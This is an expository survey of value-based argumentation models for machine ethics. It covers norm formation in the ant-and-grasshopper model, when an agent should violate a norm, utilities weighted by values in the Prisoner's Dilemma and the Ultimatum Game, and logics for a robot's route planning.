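Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, uses the model to work out which norms a small society might adopt and why. Each state has five digits. They record whether the ant is alive, whether the grasshopper is alive, how much food the ant has (0 for none, 1 for enough, 2 for a surplus), how much the grasshopper has, and whether it is summer (1) or winter (0). For the parable, the father replaces the ant and the son replaces the grasshopper. These states matter most:

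- q1 (11001): it is summer, both are alive and neither has a store of food.
- q2 (11000): both played, winter has come and there is no food. Both then die.
- q3 (11220): both worked, and each has a surplus for the winter.
- q6 (11200): the ant worked and the grasshopper played.
- q5: winter is ending and both are alive. They arrive here from q3, or from q6 if the ant gives food.
- q7: the ant has refused, which costs the grasshopper its life.

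The agents have eight actions: work, play, ask, give, refuse, eat, feast and die. Food does not keep through the summer, so at the end of winter they feast on whatever is left. The only states that involve a real choice are q1, where each agent works or plays, and q6, where the ant gives or refuses. The original labels are life and pleasure for each character (L_a, L_g, P_a and P_g).

Work is unpleasant now and pays off in winter, so the one-step argument scheme from the insulin case could not produce the case for it. Bench-Capon uses the fuller list of reasons from 2014, which covers the next move as well, and gives each agent four arguments in q1:

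- A: you should not play, because playing puts your life at risk.
- B: you should work, because work makes later pleasure possible.
- C: you should play, because playing is a pleasure.
- D: you should not work, because working is unpleasant.

An agent that ranks life above pleasure will normally work, because an agent that plays survives only if the other works and then also gives up some pleasure to feed it. Bench-Capon derives a first norm from this, that playing is forbidden, and finds that all three families of moral theory support it. A consequentialist wants to avoid q2, a deontologist cannot will that everyone plays, and a virtuous agent prefers life to pleasure.

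The theories help less in q6. The argument for giving is that refusing demotes the grasshopper's life, and the argument for refusing is that giving demotes the ant's own pleasure. With only these labels, the ant of the fable seems wrong to refuse, because it fails the moral test from the insulin case, which was that nobody should rank a lesser value of their own above a more important value of someone else's.

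Bench-Capon justifies the ant's refusal by adding the value of justice (J). Refusing promotes justice because the grasshopper knew that winter was coming and chose to live off another's work. Giving can promote mercy (M), so the ant faces the same choice as the father.

| Values considered | Order | Choice in q6 |
|---|---|---|
| Life, pleasure | L_g > P_a | give |
| Life, pleasure | P_a > L_g | refuse (selfishly) |
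| Life, pleasure, justice | J > L_g > P_a | refuse (justly) |
| Life, pleasure, justice, mercy | M > J > L_g > P_a | give |

*Rules are Made to be Broken*, by Bench-Capon and Modgil, offers another description. If the ant enjoyed the singing, the food is payment for a service, and justice belongs on the move to q5 instead. The same value then supports feeding the grasshopper in one model and starving it in another. No ranking of the values can show which model is right, so modellers make much of the moral judgement when they label the moves, before they rank the values.

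### From a work ethic to a social order

A norm against playing will not last if idlers can count on a meal. Bench-Capon relies on simulations by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which norms collapsed unless agents punished both violators and those who failed to punish them. He therefore adds a second norm that forbids giving food. In this model the ant gives up nothing by punishing, since refusing food serves its pleasure as well as justice, so a just ant and a selfish one behave identically.

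The parable suggests a milder norm than a ban on giving. The son repents and is forgiven, though the father presumably won't forgive him every year. Bench-Capon replaces the ban with two norms, which allow giving food only once and make it obligatory to meet the first request. An agent has to know about earlier offences to apply these norms, so the state needs an extra entry to record them, just as the insulin simulation needed one to record Hal's debt.

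A society that kept to the original two norms would cycle through q1, q3 and q5 forever. Bench-Capon imagines its critics complaining that the feasts only make up for the toil, that nobody has any choice, and that there is no time for art or science. He answers by dividing play into approved play, which promotes culture, and idle play, which promotes frivolity. He then sketches how the norms might develop. If some agents are strong enough to demand food, the ant can no longer refuse them, and playing stops being dangerous for the strong. They might acquire a duty to promote culture, while everyone else learns to value deference. If agents buy food instead, the society needs a norm that people honour their agreements, and it needs the accompanying value of honesty. Once people will pay for entertainment, the ban on play can become an obligation to work or to engage in approved play.

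For the society with money, Bench-Capon proposes the order life > honesty > culture > generosity > deference > justice > pleasure > frivolity. He still wants to distinguish people who cannot work from people who choose not to, but the ban on feeding the idle depended on ranking justice above the grasshopper's life. Since this order puts life first, even an idle grasshopper seems to have a claim to be fed.

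### Removing the option or punishing it

Agents can justify a norm in this way and still not follow it. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil describe the two usual ways of getting software agents to comply and find both inadequate.

A designer can remove the forbidden actions, which is how the social laws in the train example work. Deleting the move from q6 to q5 makes every ant behave as in the fable, and deleting the move from q6 to q7 makes every father forgive. Model checking can then prove that the agents never reach the unwanted state, but the proof covers only the states in the model. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate the danger with an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The authorities put up bollards to keep vehicles out of a park, someone has a heart attack inside, and the ambulance cannot get in. The bollards were meant to keep people in the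 park safe, but they may cause one of them to die. Bench-Capon also cites the view that a rule nobody can break is not really a norm and is closer to a rule of a game.

The alternative is to give agents explicit rules, often with sanctions attached. Some sanctions work as a charge, like a library fine, which makes the violation acceptable to whoever issued the norm. Others are meant to deter. Like bollards, rules cause problems when something unforeseen happens, and deterrents make this worse by also discouraging agents who have a good reason to disobey. The authority could waive the penalty, but only if it agreed that the violation was justified. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that dissidents such as Gandhi and Mandela could not expect such agreement. Agents who think they can escape punishment may also break the norm for no good reason.

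### Choosing when and how to break a rule

Bench-Capon and Modgil themselves propose giving agents the values that the norms serve, so that an agent can work out what to do without consulting the norm. Hare, whose case-first view of morality also shaped the insulin model, sees a moral rule as a stored conclusion that saves the agent from repeating earlier hard thinking. The rule is good enough for ordinary cases, but in an unusual one the agent applies the method of the insulin case to every available action, including the forbidden ones. An agent that decides to disobey may accept the sanction as a fair consequence, or expect the authority to waive it. Bench-Capon and Modgil do not give a test for when a case is unusual enough to need this reasoning.

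The worked example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which serves progress and safety. Each state is written as four digits, which show in order whether there is an obstruction (0 for none, 1 for slow-moving, 2 for stationary), whether there is an oncoming vehicle (0 for none, 1 for one that can stop safely, 2 for one that cannot), whether the agent's car can stop safely (0 if it can), and whether there has been a collision (0 if not). In state 2100, a stationary obstacle blocks the agent's lane and a car is approaching in the other one, but both cars can stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 joint actions. The table groups these actions by their effect on the progress (P) and safety (S) of the agent itself (s), the oncoming driver (o) and any pedestrians (p).

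| Agent's car | Oncoming car | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows | any action | P(s), S(s): the agent hits the obstacle |
| Stops | any action | P(s) |
| Changes lane | continues or slows | P(s), P(o), S(s), S(o): head-on collision |
| Changes lane | stops | P(o) |
| Changes lane | changes lane | P(o), S(o) |
| Changes lane | mounts the pavement | perhaps S(p) |
| Mounts the pavement | any action | perhaps S(p), and possibly for several people |

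The first two rows comply with the rule, but both demote something the rule was meant to protect, which gives the agent a reason to consider violating it. Changing lane works well only if the other driver stops, so an agent that ranks safety above progress stops and waits. A reckless agent pulls out and relies on the other driver to be less reckless. If both drivers reason this way, they crash. The two selfish agents in the insulin simulation similarly relied on each other to act.

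Now suppose there is no oncoming car, so the state is 2000. Changing lane demotes nothing, stopping demotes the agent's progress, and mounting the pavement might hurt somebody. The analysis therefore implies both that the agent should break the rule and that it should do so by changing lane rather than driving on the pavement.

This is a rather easy test of value-based reasoning. When the road is clear, the values do not conflict, so any order that gives progress some weight produces the same answer. When a car is coming, they do conflict, and the recommendation for most drivers is to obey. Bench-Capon and Modgil deliberately set aside the exceptions that real traffic law makes for passing a parked car.

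Bench-Capon and Modgil also consider a harder case, in which the ant has agreed to pay the grasshopper for a summer of singing and the harvest fails. Either the ant pays and starves, or it keeps the food and the grasshopper starves. Thomas Aquinas held that a person in urgent need may take another's property when there is no other remedy, and Bench-Capon and Modgil think the ant could break its promise on this principle. It could also put honour before its life and pay. They regard both choices as justifiable, and they note that Aquinas's principle would equally allow the grasshopper to steal from the ant.

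### Three ways to build the agent

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) returns to the fable to compare three designers, each of whom builds agents according to one family of moral theory. He requires only that an ethical agent behave as an ethical human would, and he leaves the moral thinking to the designer. Each design must determine whether agents work or play in q1 and whether they give food in q6.

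Like a chess program, a consequentialist agent needs a function to score outcomes and a procedure to search them. In q1, an agent that looks only one step ahead will favour play, because it doesn't see the risk of death further on. But even an agent that sees the risk needs a reason to prefer a long life to a pleasant one, and Bench-Capon notes that nobody thought the worse of Achilles for choosing glory and an early death. For an objective basis he uses Abraham Maslow's five levels of human needs, which Maslow held people should satisfy from the lowest up. Food is at level 1, the fellowship of a communal feast at level 3, and fulfilment from solitary play at level 5, so the agent should work. In q6 the same ranking favours giving, until the agent considers that an idler who gets fed will come back in later years. Bench-Capon concludes that the best policy may be to give once or twice and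 then refuse.

This design suits large problems with clear rules, but it fails when the designer's diagram is incomplete. For example, an ant that reasons from the original diagram will refuse to share food even if the grasshopper has a gun, and will be shot.

In the deontological design, which is the simplest, the designer deletes play from q1 and giving from q6, and the agents cycle through the good states. The rule for q6 has a purpose only if somebody can still break the rule for q1, so it assumes that some agents are outside the designer's control. Bench-Capon recommends this design for small, closed systems such as electronic marketplaces, where a designer can foresee every situation. The design handles exceptions badly, and its agents cannot break a rule even when they should. If the armed grasshopper shoots a rule-following ant, Bench-Capon calls the ant a martyr, and by its own theory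 it has still done the right thing.

Since he knew of few if any agents built on virtue ethics, Bench-Capon proposes a way to make one:

1. The designer expresses virtues and vices as preferences between needs. Ranking one's own higher-level need above another's more basic need is selfish. Ranking the other's more basic need first is altruistic. Ranking another's higher-level need above one's own more basic need is sacrificial, which is admirable but not required.
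2. The agent generates arguments and objections from the AATS+V, as in the insulin case.
3. It adds arguments that other agents supply, such as the grasshopper's remark that it has a gun.
4. It decides what to believe about the situation and about what the others will do.
5. It evaluates all these arguments by its own value order, which the designer has checked for vices.
6. It acts on the result, and can cite the arguments it accepted and rejected if anyone asks for an explanation.

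In q1 this agent works, because playing is imprudent if the agent ignores the danger and selfish if it counts on the other agent's sacrifice. In q6 altruism favours giving, as does promise-keeping if the two had agreed to take turns. If the grasshopper simply idled, justice favours refusing and tolerance favours a second chance, and Bench-Capon accepts either. The ranking of needs alone cannot justify refusing, because an ant that feasts while the grasshopper starves is selfish by the definitions in step 1. Refusing is acceptable only if justice, which is not part of the ranking, overrides it.

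Bench-Capon sees two main strengths in the design. The agent can learn from others about things its designer missed, and it can give excuses that people understand. He imagines a chess player who forces a draw by repeating moves when the team needs a win. A consequentialist program can explain the draw only by reporting that it maximised its score. The virtue-based agent has an explicit argument about the team's needs, and if it rejected that argument to protect its own record, anyone can identify the vice. The design also requires more uncertain judgements about probability, risk and trust, and an agent that listens to others is vulnerable to lies and threats.

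Bench-Capon compares the three agents by reasoning about the fable and does not run them against each other. Most of the advantages he finds come from argumentation, not virtue ethics. A consequentialist agent could also use the news about the gun to revise its diagram, and Bench-Capon himself calls his proposal somewhat like consequentialism with the evaluation criteria made explicit.

### Who ranks the values

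Every verdict so far depends on an acceptable ordering of values, which the method does not produce. Once deference counted as a value, the same reasoning that justified a ban on idleness also justified different duties for the strong and the weak. Bench-Capon says explicitly that the designer supplies the virtues and their priority.

Bench-Capon and Modgil answer that the designer should take the value order from the society in which the agent will act. Court decisions are one source, because judges often have to prefer one value to another. The program AGATHA builds successive theories of a set of cases until it finds the one that explains them best, and that theory includes a value order. Stories are another source. *Understanding narratives with argumentation* (Bex and Bench-Capon, 2014) treats a story as an argument for a particular value order. Bench-Capon and Modgil prefer these sources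 to mining large datasets because mining finds common patterns, whereas a single court ruling can establish an exception. They expect several acceptable orders to emerge and think some diversity among agents may be useful.

This gives the designer places to look for values, but the sources conflict. The fable and the parable support opposite choices in q6, so a designer who consults both still has to choose between them. Courts can also enforce an order that later generations reject. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention that Victorian England transported people for stealing food, and they accept that legal values change over time. But an agent that took its values from the courts of its day would probably have sided against Gandhi and Mandela, whom they cite as examples of justified disobedience.

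## The Ultimatum Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma: valuing actions whose outcome depends on others

An agent that knows what it values can still be unsure how to act, because it chooses only its own part of a joint action. In the road example, changing lane worked well only if the oncoming car stopped. The labels in an AATS+V belong to whole joint actions, so an argument built from them supports a move for both drivers, although each driver controls only one car. In the insulin dilemma, CQ17 was the question of whether the other agent would do its part, but the model provided no good way to answer it.

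In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (2018), Atkinson and Bench-Capon proposed a method that uses only the reasoning agent's own beliefs and preferences, and tried it on two games from experimental economics. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a respondent a share of a sum of money. If the respondent accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything.

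### Guessing what others will do

Under the earlier method, an agent picked the transition it preferred and argued for doing its own part in it. If someone objected that the others might act differently, the agent could reply that the resulting outcome was also acceptable, or that the others would not act that way. To support the second reply, the agent has to construct an AATS+V for each other agent, using that agent's beliefs, value order and expectations about everyone else.

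An agent can predict what others will do by assuming that they resemble itself or that they care only about money, but neither assumption works well. Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite evidence that agents who assume others resemble them tend to perform badly. If respondents in the Ultimatum Game cared only about money, they would accept any offer, and a proposer who relied on this would offer almost nothing. But a meta-analysis of 37 papers found that proposers offer 40% of the money on average and that respondents reject 16% of offers.

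### One action, several outcomes

The new method evaluates an action by considering every joint action that contains it. The agent first gives each value a numerical weight. If it gives its own money a weight of 1 and another player's money a weight of 0.5, each unit the other player gains matters half as much as a unit of its own. The calculation for an action α has four steps:

1. List the joint actions available in the current state in which the agent does α. Call the one the agent hopes for j0 and the one that is worst for it jw.
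2. For each joint action j, record the extent e_i(j) to which it affects each value i. The number is positive if j promotes the value and negative if j demotes it.
3. Multiply each extent by the value's weight w_i and add the results to get the utility of j: u(j) = Σ e_i(j) × w_i.
4. Combine the two utilities: EU(α) = p × u(j0) + (1 – p) × u(jw), where p is the probability that j0 results.

EU(α) is an expected utility, an average of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The formula assumes that the agent gets either the outcome it hopes for or the worst one, so the result is exact when an action has only two outcomes and a lower bound when it has more. For the driver who changes lane, the formula treats every response except stopping as a head-on collision, even if the other driver would probably swerve. Comparing lower bounds can therefore rank an action with one terrible but unlikely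 outcome below an action that is worse on average.

Adding more agents does not complicate the calculation much. If n agents have m actions each, there are mⁿ joint actions, but the agent only has to distinguish the outcomes that its own action can have. Suppose one respondent in six would reject a fair offer, and respondents decide independently. A single respondent accepts with probability 83%. With five respondents, a majority accepts with probability 96%, but all five accept with probability only 40%.

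Atkinson and Bench-Capon also changed the valuation function δ to take the joint action into account. In their example, Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not. The pair ends up with fish whoever does the fishing, but only Tom's fishing promotes pleasure. Stealing the insulin and receiving it as a gift can now have different labels.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

Each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. A player who defects is certain of at least 1, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon take mutual defection as the baseline and count only gains and losses relative to it.

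Besides the players' money (M1 and M2), the model includes guilt (G1 and G2) and self-esteem (S1 and S2). A player's guilt value is demoted when they defect against a cooperator, and their self-esteem is demoted when they cooperate and the other player defects. The table gives the extents published in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others*.

| Joint action | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Effect on values |
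|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | M1 +2, M2 +2 |
| j2 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | M1 –1, M2 +4, S1 –1, G2 –1 |
| j3 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 | M1 +4, M2 –1, S2 –1, G1 –1 |
| j4 | defects | defects | 1, 1 | none |

Suppose player 1 cares only about its own money, and let p be the probability that player 2 cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p – (1 – p), or 3p – 1, and defecting is worth 4p. Defecting is better for every p, as in standard game theory.

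Suppose player 1 gives player 2's money a weight of 0.5. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 + (0.5 × 2) = 3, cooperating with a defector is worth –1 + (0.5 × 4) = 1, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 4 – 0.5 = 3.5. Cooperating has an expected utility of 3p + (1 – p) = 1 + 2p, and defecting has an expected utility of 3.5p. The two are equal at p = 2/3, and cooperating is better when p is lower. The table adds two more players, one who also feels guilt and one who also cares about self-esteem.

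| Player 1's weights | Cooperate | Defect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 = 1 | 3p – 1 | 4p | defect |
| M1 = 1, M2 = 0.5 | 1 + 2p | 3.5p | cooperate if p < 0.67 |
| M1 = 1, M2 = 0.5, G1 = 1 | 1 + 2p | 2.5p | cooperate |
| M1 = 1, M2 = 0.5, S1 = 1 | 3p | 3.5p | defect |

The second player, strangely, cooperates when it expects the other to defect and defects when it expects the other to cooperate. The arithmetic is correct, because cooperating with a defector costs player 1 one unit and gives the other player four. But in the experiments that Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite as evidence against pure self-interest, many people rewarded cooperation and punished its absence. A fixed weight on the other player's money cannot represent this, because it doesn't depend on how the other player behaves.

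### From numbers back to arguments

Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn these results into three argument schemes, which an adviser could use with a player or two teammates could use with each other:

- The argument from dominance recommends an action because its expected utility is at least as high as any alternative's for every p.
- The argument from probability of cooperation recommends it because its expected utility is higher when p is above, or below, a stated crossover point.
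- The argument from positive expected utility recommends it because its expected utility is never negative.

An opponent can object that a value is irrelevant, that the argument omits a relevant one, or that a weight is too high or too low. If the argument relies on a crossover point, the opponent can also ask for a reason to expect p to be on the side that supports the argument.

In the sample dialogue, White first argues from dominance for defecting, considering only M1. Black replies that the other player's money matters too and, giving it a weight of 0.5, recommends cooperating if p is below 0.67. White can then deny that the other player's money matters, bring in self-esteem, argue that p is above 0.67, or reduce the weight.

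The payoffs determine how far White must reduce it. If w is the weight on M2, cooperating is better when p < (4w – 1)/(1 + w). Cooperating is never better when w is 0.25 or less, and defecting is never better when w is two-thirds or more. The published dialogue at one point mistakenly gives the lower limit as 0.2 instead of 0.25.

If White insists on a low weight, the outcome depends on the type of dialogue. When White tries to persuade Black, Black decides what Black values, and White can only suggest changes. When they are deciding together, they have to negotiate the weights. Black can also use the argument from positive expected utility, since 1 + 2p is never negative. But 3.5p is never negative either, so the same argument supports defecting. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call the scheme rather weak and see it mainly as a reply to the objection that an action does harm.

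The dominance arguments don't depend on predicting the other player's move, but when there is a crossover point, the agent needs at least a rough idea of p. This single probability takes the place of a full theory of the other player's mind, and the agent may be able to estimate it from past behaviour.

### The Ultimatum Game

For the Ultimatum Game, Atkinson and Bench-Capon sort offers into four kinds and use six values: the proposer's money (M1), the respondent's money (M2), generosity (G), equality (E), the proposer's contentment (C1) and the respondent's contentment (C2). In the table, a plus sign marks a value that the result promotes, and a minus sign marks one that it demotes.

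| Offer | If the respondent accepts | If the respondent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 50%) | + M1, M2, G, C2; – E | + G; – M1, C1 |
| Equal (50%) | + M1, M2, G, C2 | + G; – M1, C1 |
| Fair (35% to 50%) | + M1, M2; – E | – M1 |
| Low (under 35%) | + M1, M2, C1; – E, C2 | – M1, C1 |

A proposer who cares only about M1 makes a low offer. With weights of 1 for M1, 0.3 for M2, 0.7 for G and 0.5 for C2, the proposer should, under the model, make an equal offer when acceptance is unlikely and a low offer when the probability of acceptance reaches 0.5. The equal offer does better at low probabilities because it promotes generosity even if the respondent rejects it.

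The labels still include assumptions about the other player's feelings. C2 specifies that respondents are unhappy to accept a low offer and pleased to accept a good one, and the proposer chooses only how much weight to give those feelings.

A more serious problem is that Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare all four offers in the Ultimatum Game at a single probability of acceptance. Comparing actions at the same p makes sense in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where player 2 chooses without seeing player 1's move. But in the Ultimatum Game, the respondent sees the offer first and is more likely to reject a low one, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon say in their example arguments. Their conclusion that a low offer dominates for a purely selfish proposer depends on holding the probability fixed. If respondents reject most low offers and accept equal ones, a selfish proposer should offer half.

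### Comparing the model with fifteen societies

Atkinson and Bench-Capon compared their model with a 2001 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who had people in fifteen small-scale societies play the Ultimatum Game. Henrich's team explained the differences in play between societies by how much people cooperate in their work and how much they trade. The Lamalera of Indonesia, for example, hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more, while the Machiguenga of Peru rarely work with anyone outside the family.

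The comparison covers seven of the fifteen societies. Atkinson and Bench-Capon used generosity to represent cooperation and the respondent's contentment to represent trade, and chose the other weights from descriptions of each society. Ache hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to share, so they get a weight of 1 for generosity. Hadza hunters share too, but mostly because they fear the consequences of refusing, so they get 0.

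| Society | Weights above zero | Model's choice | Most common offer observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | G = 1, M1 = 0.3 | equal | 50% |
| Orma | C2 = 1, M1 = 0.3 | equal | 50% |
| Machiguenga | M1 = 0.3 | low | under 25% |
| Ache | M1 = 1, G = 1, M2 = 0.8, E = 0.5 | equal | 50% |
| Hadza | M1 = 1, M2 = 0.8, E = 0.5 | equal if acceptance is below 0.4, otherwise low | 50% in a large camp, 20% in a small one |
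| Gnau and Au | C1 = 1, M1 = 0.5 | fair if acceptance is below 0.4, otherwise low | 40% (Gnau), 30% (Au) |

A proposer who cared only about money could also produce the Hadza result, which looks the most impressive because one set of weights accounts for two different patterns. Respondents rejected 80% of low offers in the large camp and 31% in the small one, which puts the camps on opposite sides of the crossover point. In the small camp, an offer of 20% would earn the proposer an average of about 0.69 × 80 = 55% of the money, more than an equal split could. In the large camp it would earn only 0.2 × 80 = 16%, and an equal offer would do better if respondents accepted it more than about a third of the time. The model needs extra values to produce the switch between low and equal offers only because it gives every offer the same chance of acceptance.

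The published figures do not support the Gnau result. Gnau respondents accepted 60% of offers and Au respondents 73%. Both rates exceed 0.4, the crossover point above which the model recommends a low offer. The model matches the Gnau's usual offer of 40% only if Gnau proposers expected far more rejections than they got. The match also depends on the threshold for a "fair" offer. *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2016 version of the work, sets it at 40%, slightly above the Gnau's average offer of 38%.

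### How much a good fit proves

Each society's profile has six weights, but only their relative sizes matter, so each profile has five free parameters and the six profiles have thirty. The table compares the resulting choices with eight observed offers. Many of the weights are zero, but those zeros were chosen too. The results also depend on how strongly each offer promotes each value, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon do not publish those numbers for this game.

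The model is so flexible that it could hardly have failed to fit the data. For each of the four kinds of offer, the same paper includes a sample profile that makes that offer dominant, so some set of weights would have matched whatever a society usually offered. The fit shows that the model can describe the differences between societies, but it is very weak evidence that these values cause them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call the results encouraging and acknowledge that the profiles reflect their own opinions. They propose a better test, in which researchers would first measure people's values with a questionnaire and then use them to predict how those people play.

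Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, put a simpler model to a more demanding test, using 5,950 demands and replies from five laboratory studies. Their agents had only two values, wealth and fairness, and the more weight an agent gave to one, the less it gave to the other. Two parameters set the average and spread of this balance across agents. In first rounds, people demanded 562 out of 1,000 on average and accepted 81% of demands. With the best parameter settings, the agents demanded 561 on average and accepted 82%.

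Matching two averages by adjusting two parameters is also weak evidence for the model, and Mercuur and colleagues say that researchers should check the settings against independent data on people's values. But their comparison did rule out agents who learned from experience and cared only about money, since no setting let them match both averages. At their best, these agents made realistic demands but accepted only 60% of them. The value-based agents never changed their behaviour, whereas people's demands rose slightly over ten rounds. Adding some agents who followed perceived norms brought the averages within the human range in most rounds, though the simulated respondents still learned differently from people.

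Mercuur and colleagues also tried three ways of combining the two values, wealth and fairness. One was a weighted sum, which is how Atkinson and Bench-Capon calculate utility. With a weighted sum, an agent's best demand is all the money if wealth has more than twice the weight of fairness, and exactly half otherwise. Real demands, however, are spread around the average. Mercuur and colleagues got a similar spread only with a formula that penalises an agent heavily for leaving either value almost unsatisfied.

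### What weights give up

A pure ranking of values ignores amounts. If player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranks its own money above the other player's, it defects, however little cooperating would cost it and however much the other player would gain. With weights, a large gain in a less important value can outweigh a small loss in a more important one.

The drawback is that any value can be given up in such a trade. In the insulin dilemma, the morally correct order ranked Carla's life above any amount of Hal's money. Suppose Hal instead gives her life a thousand times the weight of one unit of his money. He will then accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of her death to save that unit, because the expected loss is only half a unit. A larger weight reduces the risk he will accept, but never to zero.

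Adding up weighted values also makes the result depend on how finely the modeller divides the values. An accepted high offer in the Ultimatum Game promotes the respondent's money, the respondent's contentment and the proposer's generosity, so one transfer of money counts three times. In value-based argumentation, by contrast, three arguments from lesser values do not combine to defeat one from a greater value.

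Weights are also harder to justify than rankings. Most people can say whether they care more about their own money than a stranger's, but few could explain why the stranger's deserves 0.5 and not 0.25, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma that difference changes the recommendation. In *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had seen it as an advantage that their approach didn't require estimating weights. The Dictator Game has only one decision-maker, so they didn't need to forecast another player's move.

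However, an agent does not always need precise weights. With the payoffs above, anyone who gives the other player's money at least two-thirds the weight of their own can cooperate without settling on an exact figure. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that a group can likewise agree on an action while disagreeing about the weights, as long as everyone's weights fall within the range that supports it.

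## A robot crossing the road: a logic that speaks about values directly

An AATS+V contains value labels, but ATL, the logic used with it, cannot refer to them. It can express that Hal has a strategy for staying alive, but not that the strategy demotes Carla's life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore built their arguments outside the logic, by reading the labels off the diagram. In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022) extend a simple logic of actions to express both whether a plan reaches a goal and which values it promotes or demotes on the way. Their example is a robot that has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy for its user.

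### Three ways to the pharmacy

A value-based transition system, written VT, has three components:

- T, a transition system that is deterministic, like an AATS.
- A value system, which is a finite set of values and a ranking that covers every pair of them and may include ties.
- δ, a valuation function. δ(+, v) is the set of moves that promote the value v, and δ(–, v) is the set of moves that demote it. A move can be in neither set.

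A move here consists of a state, an action and the next state, so two actions with the same result can have different labels, as in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's revised δ.

The robot is the only agent in the system. A label on its own move stands in for the drivers who make the road dangerous. Luo and colleagues leave other agents' actions to future work.

The robot starts at home, in state s0, and the proposition p is true when the robot is at the pharmacy. The robot ranks its own safety (sf) above its good condition (gc), which means staying dry, and good condition above the neighbour's privacy (pv).

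| Plan | What the robot does | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| α1, α6 | cuts through the neighbour's garden | – | pv |
| α2, α3 | keeps to the path, crosses away from the crosswalk | pv | sf |
| α2, α4, α5 | keeps to the path, uses the crosswalk, steps into water | pv, sf | gc |

The basic formula □α φ means that φ is true after action α. For example, □α1 □α6 p is true at s0, because the garden route leads to the pharmacy. For any plan β1, …, βn, Luo and colleagues then add two kinds of statement:

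- VT, s ⊨+v □β1 … □βn φ holds if φ is true in the state that the whole plan leads to and at least one move along the way is in δ(+, v).
- VT, s ⊨–v □β1 … □βn φ holds if φ is true in that state and at least one move along the way is in δ(–, v).

A program can check these conditions for a plan of any length, whereas the original argument scheme for the insulin case covered only one step. Both statements can hold for the same plan and value if one move promotes the value and a later one demotes it, which is the situation CQ8 covers.

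The extension is modest, however. The value is attached to the sign ⊨, not written inside the formula, so the language has no way to negate such a statement or build it into a longer one. The "at least one move" condition also doesn't measure how often, or how much, a plan affects a value.

### How the arguments settle the choice

Each statement that holds becomes an argument. When a plan reaches the goal, each value it promotes gives an ordinary argument for following it, and each value it demotes gives a blocking argument against it. Ordinary arguments for different plans attack each other, and so do an ordinary and a blocking argument about the same plan. As in the insulin case, an attack succeeds unless the attacker's value ranks below the target's.

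The table yields six arguments, one for each value listed in its last two columns. The decisive argument is that the crosswalk plan promotes safety. Nothing defeats it, because the only arguments that attack it rest on lower-ranked values. It defeats the objection about the water, since safety outranks good condition, and the argument for crossing elsewhere, which rests only on privacy. The robot therefore uses the crosswalk, even though it gets wet.

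Luo and colleagues prove that an extension never supports two different plans, and never contains arguments both for and against the same plan. The robot therefore doesn't need the extra rule about effective arguments that Hal needed to reach a decision.

Oddly, the method can never recommend a plan that promotes no value, because there is no argument for such a plan. The garden route is one example, so the robot could not choose it even if privacy did not matter. Suppose the robot ranked good condition above safety. The water would then rule out the crosswalk plan and the danger would rule out crossing elsewhere, leaving no recommended plan, although the garden route harms only privacy, the lowest-ranked value. Nor could the method recommend a plan that reached the pharmacy without affecting any value.

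Contrary to what Luo and colleagues say, their approach can select a plan that demotes the most important value, if the plan also promotes that value. Suppose the robot crosses two roads and uses the crosswalk at only one. The safety arguments for and against this route defeat each other, so each can belong to a preferred extension. The route therefore counts as optimal, as does one that uses crosswalks at both roads.

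### Filtering before planning

In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) use values to exclude actions before planning starts. An agent sets a threshold for each value and scores each proposition on the values it bears on. A proposition is acceptable if no score falls below its threshold. For example, someone with a low threshold for taste will drink bad coffee or good coffee, while someone with a high threshold will drink only good coffee.

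The agent may then use only actions that make acceptable propositions true. In the worked example, p1 is unacceptable and p2, p3 and p4 are acceptable. At the start p1 and p2 are true, and the goal is p4. There are three actions:

- O1 requires p1 and p2, makes p3 true and makes p1 false.
- O2 requires p2 and makes p3 true.
- O3 requires p3 and makes p4 true.

The agent can do O1 and then O3, which gets rid of p1, or O2 and then O3, which leaves p1 true. Both plans are permitted. Wyner and colleagues then add an action that requires p3 and makes both p1 and p4 true. The filter forbids it, and their Prolog test program finds no additional plans. Yet doing O2 and then the forbidden action would end in the same state as doing O2 and then O3. The filter thus treats bringing about something bad differently from leaving it in place, a distinction one would expect more from a deontologist than from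 a consequentialist.

A stricter version requires an action to remove any unacceptable proposition among its preconditions. This version still permits O2 followed by O3, because neither has p1 as a precondition. Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between permitted plans to future work.

They call their theory satisficing, meaning that an outcome only has to be good enough. They object that an AATS+V can record that an action promotes a value, but not that the agent already has enough of it. For example, drinking one beer may promote happiness, but drinking eight leads to a hangover.

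Dalmas, an older architecture from 2003, combines a filter with a ranking. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2018) defines a Dalmas as having sets of agents, states and actions, together with four functions. For the agent whose turn it is, these functions give the feasible actions, the permitted actions, a preference order and the set to choose from. In the simple version, the agent chooses from its most preferred permitted actions.

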